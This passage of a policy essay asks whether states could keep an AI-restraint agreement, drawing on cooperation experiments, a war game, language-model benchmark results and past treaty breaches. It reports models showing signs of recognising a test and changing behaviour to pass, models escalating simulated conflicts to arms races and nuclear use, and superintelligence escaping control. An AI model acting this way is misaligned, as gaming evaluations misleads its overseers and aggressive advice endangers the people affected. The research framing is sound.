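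| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the six groups that fell short with a range of 145 to 155, the chance of avoiding disaster was still at least 30%. With a range only ten chips wider, the chance was zero in every group. The experimenters recruited all the players from the same student population, so those in one game were no less honest than those in another. Players kept their promises when they had reason to expect others to do the same.

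This is discouraging for AI, where experts disagree about whether the danger line is near, far or nonexistent. A government could tell itself that one more advance will almost certainly not be fatal. A treaty can set a precise limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, but a government that doubts the limit marks the real danger could still use that excuse.

However, the collapse also depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, full cooperation could hold with a range of 100 chips if disaster cost each player at least €95. The experimenters couldn't impose such a loss on students who started with €31. A government that expects human extinction if the line is crossed has far more to lose than it saves by cheating, so it might hold back even with only a vague idea of where the line is. A government that expects a damaging but survivable accident is closer to the students' position.

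Groups that know where a dangerous threshold lies can still fail to avoid it if doing so requires large contributions. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play an online game in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens, and members of a group that missed its target lost 90% of the tokens they had left. All the groups that needed 100 tokens reached their target, but only 64% of those that needed 150 did. A player who contributed an equal share of the higher target had 10 tokens left if the group succeeded, compared with 4 for someone who contributed nothing and let the group fail. When the higher target was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200, only 28% of groups reached 150.

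Halfway through, some groups that had been preparing for a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens received a warning that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more after that, but only 36% reached 150, which was not significantly better than the groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the start. Groups had typically contributed about 60 tokens before the warning, and under the rules they could add at most 100 more. A less precise warning, which placed the threshold between 135 and 165, led only 28% of groups to reach 150.

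MIRI hopes that a near miss with AI could quickly change what governments are willing to do. In this experiment, people responded to an alarm, but by then they had left themselves too much to do. Pledges made after the halfway point were also much better than opening pledges at predicting what groups would pay, so it may help to have states renew their commitments as the evidence changes.

### When the lowest effort decides

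The dyke has a direct counterpart in the laboratory, in an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the rules in detail. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7. The student's payoff in dollars was

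0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so the best outcome required only confidence in the others and no sacrifice.

Students could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Their first choices varied widely, then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% had reached the lowest effort possible.

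Suppose a student in a group of 16 thinks that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability p and otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if p¹⁵ is at least one half, so the student must be about 95% sure of each person. With a single partner, 50% would be enough. Crawford observes that people tend to find maximum effort worth the risk when the group is small, but not when it is large.

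The experimenters also made effort free for a few rounds. In the first, 84% of students chose 7, and by the fifth, 96% did. Then effort became costly again, and within five rounds 84% were choosing the lowest level, even though they had just seen nearly everyone cooperate. States that cooperate on measures requiring little sacrifice, such as sharing safety research, may learn little about whether they can trust each other on measures requiring more.

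Communication might have helped these students, as it helped Barrett and Dannenberg's groups when the danger line was known. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, volunteers played a version of Milinski's game in groups of 3, 7 or 11, and some groups could exchange very simple messages. Those groups did better, but the messages did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, who determine the outcome in a weakest-link problem.

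Some forms of punishment can influence a defector. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, recommends letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. In the repeated RAND game, by contrast, a country punishes its rival by racing too, which creates the danger both wanted to avoid. Sanctions and limits on chip exports would let states punish a defector while still restraining themselves. Irwin also recommends better and faster public information about who is cooperating.

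Unlike these students, real governments can inspect each other, negotiate for years and impose penalties, which could make restraint easier. But they can also gain much more by cheating. A free rider in these games saves a few euros but gets no power over the other players, whereas a state that builds superintelligence alone might hope to dominate the rest. The laboratory results are therefore more informative about governments that fear catastrophe and don't trust each other than about a government that seeks that power.

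### Playing out the race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, gives players something to win. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on almost 200 hours of play from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Other players came from universities, think tanks and insurance companies.

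The players usually form four teams, two running the American and Chinese governments and two running technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among possible advances, and may keep its choices secret. The aim is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI and would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides how the teams' actions turn out, often by rolling dice.

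Racing was the norm in the games. When research was public, companies almost always raced each other. Governments raced through their companies in most games, and directly against each other in a large minority. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could erase a careful team's lead in the last turn.

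Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to defect. Defecting was harder if the players had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected anyway. Many agreements came too late, in hasty negotiations near the end, and some collapsed into cyberattacks or war in the final minutes.

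Players who negotiated early and built trust had the best chance of a good outcome. Pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such pauses may be less realistic. They also came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic states will keep their independence, whoever wins. Without one, the losing side may see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as MAIM's supporters would expect. But the risk of such an attack had not kept the leader from trying, and military conflict never improved the outcome.

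Even an agreement that everyone obeyed did not guarantee survival. A dice roll typically decided whether the finished AI was safe, because the players might cooperate perfectly and still fail to solve the technical problem. If several teams finished at once, each rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome.

The players' decisions are more informative than these endings. The designers wrote the rules and the facilitators judged how safe each system was, so the endings are not evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option of waiting until the system was safer. No team chose to wait, although many players knew a lot about the risks.

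Still, a real minister might decide differently from a player. The game ends with the session, so a team that waits gives up its last chance to win and has no future to protect. Asking every party whether it wants to defect may also give some players the idea. Most participants were educated Europeans and Americans, and they usually portrayed China as the more consistent and safety-minded of the two governments, which may reflect the players more than it reflects China. Trust and agreements usually suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch between portraying one party's president and the other's.

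The record of the games is thin. The three facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of them. The findings come from a structured discussion of what the facilitators remembered, so they report frequencies as "usually" or "in a few games" instead of giving counts. They also helped design the game and wrote up the results. Their account is good evidence that informed people can find it very hard to stop a race they know to be dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how likely real governments are to fail.

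### Language models as players

How AI models approach such choices could influence leaders who take their advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios about serious risks. In one, the model advises the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiating with its rival over autonomous weapons. Each state can accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment.

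Another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, basing each on one of six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma (490 scenarios), the stag hunt (317) and chicken (379). In chicken, each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In the main test, one model played both sides without communication between them, and it succeeded if its two choices produced the highest total payoff.

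The models succeeded in 61% of scenarios overall. Their scores differed enormously:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Game theory predicts that restraint should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash did show more restraint in the stag hunt, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 showed more in the prisoner's dilemma. On average, the choice of model mattered much more in this test than the choice of game, although strategists argue about which game describes the AI race.

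The wording also mattered. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories about prisoner's dilemmas and chicken reduced the rate of jointly best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who describes a crisis to an AI adviser as a table of gains and losses may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the people it would affect. In four models whose written reasoning the researchers examined, bad outcomes were more common when the reasoning focused on maximising the player's own payoff, and good outcomes were more common when it considered everyone's welfare.

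Cobben and colleagues then told six models that some institution was in place to help the two sides cooperate. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the success rate from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only three points. In chicken, messages and contracts made outcomes much worse. Both sides stood firm in 6% of cases without them, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to give way often decided to stand firm themselves. In a stag hunt, by contrast, assurance that a rival will hold back encourages restraint.

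A real mediator would probably achieve less. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model may follow a recommendation that a suspicious cabinet would reject. The institutions also existed only as text in the prompt, and relying on them carried no risk for a model.

The models were trained on a great deal of game theory, so they may recognise a familiar puzzle in what a minister would find a confusing crisis. In only 0.34% of samples, the researchers found signs in a model's reasoning that it knew it was being tested and changed its behaviour to pass, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The scores will also date quickly. Two of the 15 models became unavailable before the researchers could repeat their tests, and more capable models did not consistently do better, so nobody can infer from these results how their successors would behave.

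Each scenario called for a single decision, but a crisis between states involves many. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries over a series of turns. All five models they tested escalated conflicts unpredictably. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but the result shows how separate decisions to arm can add up to an arms race.

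Handing decisions to a machine could also have an advantage. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* models a version of Milinski's game in which players can choose a program in advance to play for them. In the model, groups do better when their members commit to a somewhat flawed program than when they play for themselves and make mistakes in individual rounds. In a real crisis, though, a government could usually overrule its program, and its rivals would know that.

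Much would depend on whether rival governments used the same AI. The models Cobben and colleagues retested repeated their usual choice 92% of the time, so two governments that asked the same model about the same crisis would often get matching advice. When different models played each other, joint success fell by six points on average, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that followed Claude 4.5 Opus would nearly always hold back while one that followed Grok 4.1 Fast pressed ahead. A government that expected this might choose a more aggressive model to protect itself, and its rival could do the same.

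## What happened when states broke or stayed outside earlier agreements

The players in these experiments risked losing a few euros or a game. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, with more to gain from cheating and years to hide it. Some broke agreements they had joined, and others refused to join. The cases differ in how long other states took to notice, how they responded and how much harm the breach caused.

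### The atomic agreement that never began

After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many officials and much of the public believed that the next great war would wipe out cities and kill millions, which led to something close to a consensus on survival. In January 1946, with Soviet agreement, the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. In June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the commission. He warned in a speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that there was no adequate defence against the bomb.

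The Baruch Plan proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant run by someone else would be clear evidence of a breach. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

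Baruch also estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized the authority's plants on its own territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift and certain punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect a violator. Critics such as Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

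Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in nearly the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later and could withdraw once it had the information. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, because the United States would have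 had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In October 1946 he told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and the next month he approved a proposal for permanent inspections. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up America's. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Both governments' public endorsements of international control were poor evidence of what they would do.

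On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Most American planners thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium for a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and surprised most of the American military and intelligence services. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and by 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs.

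Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it. The hardest may have been a trade-off between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where Soviet facilities were and how weak the country was, and Soviet leaders saw that exposure as a mortal danger. The same problem could arise if inspectors had to visit data centres that a country's armed forces rely on.

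Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into a single case. Governments controlled atomic research, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear facilities are easier to monitor, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. More nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it can retaliate after any attack, while nobody knows of a similar plateau for AI. That plateau helped the world survive without the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for forty years, at great expense and with several close calls, but threatening the country that built an AI can't deter the AI itself once it has escaped everyone's control.

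### Twenty years of secret biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then broke it. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek recalls that over the next two decades the country built the world's largest and most advanced biological warfare programme. He was deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's central network, which had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes years of work on a "chimera", a virus that would combine genetic material from different organisms.

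The Biological Weapons Convention made cheating easy because it has no system for checking compliance and allows defensive research, which can look much like research for attack. Mistrust also played a part in Soviet cheating. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials later said they had assumed this was a trick. If they believed that, they were like a stag hunter who expects his partner to go after a hare instead, and without inspections nobody could show them they were wrong.

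The first public sign of the programme came from an accident in April 1979, when a filter failed at a military plant in Sverdlovsk and anthrax spores escaped. Between 60 and 100 people died, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany published a vague report that October, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow the following year.

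Many scientists were not convinced. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describe the doubts of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian was living in Sverdlovsk at the time and noticed nothing unusual. Others pointed out that even an anthrax leak from a laboratory would not prove a breach, because the laboratory might have been doing permitted defensive work.

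Defectors did more than the accident to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme there. In May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow. When Alibek delivered a written denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told him he knew none of it was true. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk that traced the deaths to the military plant. Two historians quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* say that officials did not obey Yeltsin's order. American government reports in the 2020s still accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

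The other members therefore needed about seven years to suspect the breach and another thirteen to be sure of it. They never used the convention's formal complaint procedure, which leads to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The article *Biological Weapons Convention* records only one use of the procedure, by Russia in 2022, to pursue a debunked conspiracy theory about laboratories in Ukraine. Iraq also had a secret programme in the 1980s. UN inspectors searched for it after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and even with sweeping powers they took four years to get Iraq to admit to it.

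The convention survived and now has more than 180 members, but they did not fix its main weakness, the lack of an inspection system. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The known deaths were few for a breach of this size, partly by luck. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the programme also weaponised smallpox, which does. A similar leak of smallpox could have started an epidemic in countries that had complied with the agreement.

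### Nuclear outsiders and a nuclear leaver

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, while all other members promise not to acquire any. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty unequal, Pakistan would not sign without India, and Israel also stayed out. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though few people doubt that it does.

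These three countries never joined the treaty, so its members could not punish them for violating it. Powerful states disapproved of their nuclear programs, but the disapproval faded as those states pursued other interests with them. After India's first test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten their controls. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from some of their rules.

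States outside the treaty also weakened it by supplying its members. A network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea, all members of the treaty when the dealings began. Controlling the supply of dangerous technology works less well once a state outside the agreement becomes a supplier.

North Korea is the only member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to have announced that it was leaving and then built a bomb. It joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of help with nuclear research, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. It then delayed signing the required inspection agreement until January 1992.

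After that, it took inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only until the middle of 1992 to find that their samples did not match North Korea's declaration. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, two former diplomats who helped negotiate the treaty, the inspectors concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. In February 1993 they asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply.

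In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

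North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, gave a different account of the dispute. It said that parliament had approved inspections on the condition that no treaty member would station nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten the North with them, and that the United States had then invented a crisis. A government that expects an attack has an obvious reason to want a deterrent, and the treaty gave North Korea no protection from the United States, though outsiders may regard KCNA's account as a pretext.

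Other states disagreed about what to do. In February 2003 the IAEA board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records, and the country restarted its reactor that month. Russia and several others thought the referral was premature and might make matters worse, according to the Acronym Institute. To win them over, American officials promised not to seek sanctions right away. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, and it imposed more after the second, in 2009, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). North Korea had conducted four more tests by the end of 2017.

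Fourteen years passed between the first discrepancy and North Korea's first nuclear test. The 1994 deal kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight of those years. Earlier detection would have helped little, because no one was willing to fight a war that could have destroyed Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

No other member left the treaty in the next two decades. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with the most reason to build their own weapons, stayed in under American military protection, so the treaty survived partly because of alliances outside it. In response to its failures in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA introduced a stronger, voluntary inspection agreement in 1997.

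### Breaches that no government is known to have ordered

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Every country has ratified it. From 2010 it banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas once used in refrigeration and insulating foam. After that, CFC-11 should have entered the air only through leaks from old products, and its concentration should have fallen faster as those leaks shrank.

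Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, so the extra gas was probably coming from the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 also began to contain more of other chemicals that factories in eastern Asia release in large amounts, which suggested that the source was there. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The most likely explanation was secret production, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

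The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent undercover investigators to China, who found 18 companies in 10 provinces using CFC-11 to make foam (*China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*). The companies' motive seems to have been financial. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that new building standards had increased demand for insulating foam, while China's phase-out of the legal substitute had raised the substitute's price. Most firms in the industry were small and hard to supervise.

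At a meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates denounced the campaigners' report as "baseless accusations". Samoa's delegate said that small island states' efforts would be wasted if large producers didn't comply. Japan's delegate hinted that the country's payments to the fund that helps developing countries comply might be at risk. By November China had inspected 1,172 companies and admitted that its monitoring was extremely weak. A second nationwide inspection campaign followed in 2019. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reported that inspectors found one company had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11.

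Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| **2008–2012** | 56 | 7 |
| **Peak years, from 2014** | 70 | 15 |
| **2019** | 52 | 5 |

This is the clearest success among these cases, although parts of it remain unexplained. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the increase, and the source of the rest is unknown because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have begun before scientists exposed the breach in May 2018. According to the campaigners' comments in Cooling Post, Chinese inspectors found only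 three illegal production sites, all far too small to make the estimated 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The breach seems to have ended even though the authorities never found most of the producers.

The breach did little damage. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, estimate that the extra CFC-11 will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. More of the gas may escape from the illegal foam in the coming decades. A mistake in an agreement's rules can do more harm than cheating, and one of the protocol's exemptions may be an example. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, by Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), explains that the protocol does not restrict chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because its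 drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. The researchers now expect 3.6% to escape. This could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

The members have since begun adding monitoring stations in regions that lacked them, according to the University of Bristol. In further evidence of better compliance, *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen et al., January 2026) reported that China's emissions of a related banned gas had kept falling.

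A norm can also fail because of one person. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and the organisers of an international summit had called such births irresponsible in 2015. He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. Several foreign scientists knew of the plan and some objected privately, but none stopped it. The public learned of it only when a journalist found the trial's records, just before the announcement. His university dismissed him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, but this could not undo the edits to the twins or to a third child, born in 2019. No one is known to have repeated the experiment in the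 next few years, so the norm may have come out stronger. But thousands of laboratories had the skills to try, and it took only one researcher who misjudged the risks and the likely reaction to break the norm, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

### Agreements that absorb a defector

These cases suggest that a single breach need not destroy an agreement. Governments that discovered a violation rarely abandoned the agreement themselves, unlike players in the simplest repeated games, who defect forever after discovering a defection. The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned about the Soviet programme. Japan and South Korea did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty when North Korea did, and nobody went back to making CFCs because some Chinese firms had. Members put pressure on the violator while keeping their own promises, and in several cases they improved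 monitoring afterwards.

On this reading, the chance that at least one state defects is a poor measure of whether an agreement will fail. An agreement among ten states might have a 40% chance of at least one breach and still keep most of its benefits if the other nine comply. An AI agreement could survive an illegal training run that its members discovered and shut down before it produced anything dangerous. The discovery might even strengthen the agreement by leading to better monitoring, as the CFC-11 episode did.

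The members' loyalty, however, had much to do with how little they had to give up. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and generals had long doubted that germs were useful in battle. CFCs had affordable substitutes. Japan and South Korea had a nuclear-armed ally. A state that learned its rival was months away from superintelligence might see restraint as a far greater sacrifice.

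Agreements about weapons central to a great-power rivalry have done worse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the leading naval powers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and once the limits expired at the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan began building battleships again. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. Because the treaty had two main parties, one breach was enough to end it. An AI agreement would have many members, but if it depended mainly on the United States and China, it might be as fragile as these two treaties.

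### When there is no second chance

A consensus on surviving advanced AI also has to meet a higher standard than earlier agreements, because stopping a defector in time matters much more than keeping the agreement alive. The Biological Weapons Convention outlasted the Soviet programme, and its members kept meeting and new ones joined. But other states took about five years to notice the illegal CFC-11 and twenty to be sure about the Soviet biological weapons. If a hidden AI project needed two years to produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, detection at either speed would come too late.

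The earlier breaches were survivable for reasons that may not apply to AI. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so about 13,000 extra tonnes a year did a little extra damage, which stopped growing once the emissions fell. North Korea's neighbours can deter it because its leaders want to survive. The Soviet biological weapons programme came closest to letting one state endanger everyone, since a contagious germ could have spread worldwide from a single laboratory. The agreement did nothing to prevent that disaster. Soviet leaders chose not to use the weapons, and the worst known leak happened to involve a disease that doesn't spread between people.

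How much this weakens the encouraging reading depends on how soon a breach becomes irreversible. If AI development goes through a long stage when illegal systems can still be controlled, the CFC-11 case is a reasonable guide, because states would have time to find a violator and respond. If a hidden project could quickly produce an uncontrollable system, the Soviet case is closer, and the world would again be relying on luck. North Korea raises a further problem in either case, because states had plenty of time to respond and still could not agree on measures strong enough to stop it.

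The record of past agreements is also a biased sample, because states mostly sign agreements that require little sacrifice or let them keep what they value most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its atomic bombs and the Soviet Union to stop building one, and it was never adopted. A study of how well treaties withstand breaches leaves out failed proposals like this one, but a ban on superintelligence may resemble them more than it resembles signed treaties.

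An accident and a few defecting scientists exposed the Soviet programme. Without them, the convention might look like a complete success today. Other breaches may still be secret, and the average time to detection would be longer if historians could include them.

Counting violations can also make a treaty look less effective than it was. States that defied the Non-Proliferation Treaty are easier to identify than states that would have built weapons without it. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions and joined later in the decade. The treaty was not the only reason for any of these decisions, but a list of violations leaves out whatever it contributed to them.

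The most important gap in this record is breaches that would have killed everyone, because no one would have been left to study them. If half of all serious breaches were fatal to humanity, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of surviving four in a row. Anyone looking back on four breaches will find that humanity survived them all, however dangerous they were, so survival is very weak evidence about the next one. Better evidence comes from the details of each case, such as how far the anthrax spread, how long it took to turn the plutonium into a bomb, and who was able to stop the breach.

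## What governments, experts and the public say and do about restraint

The states in those cases were subject to existing rules. In December 2026 no agreement between states limited the development of superintelligence, so no government could yet defect from one. A consensus on survival might still exist as a shared priority. Many scientists, voters and leaders say that humans must stay in control of AI, but governments have so far given up very little to ensure this.

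### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also signed. More than 100,000 other people did too. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no sitting head of government was among the prominent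 signatories.

The first condition would guard against the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer could no longer decide alone. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, so a government could consult only its own. Researchers would also probably struggle to agree that a machine is controllable before anyone has built it. The prohibition might therefore last indefinitely, or its supporters might have to allow experiments close to what it forbids.

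### What researchers and the public think

Surveys are better evidence than signatures because people who sign a statement select themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% risk figure from this survey. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to respond.

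One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so these answers are loose impressions rather than careful forecasts.

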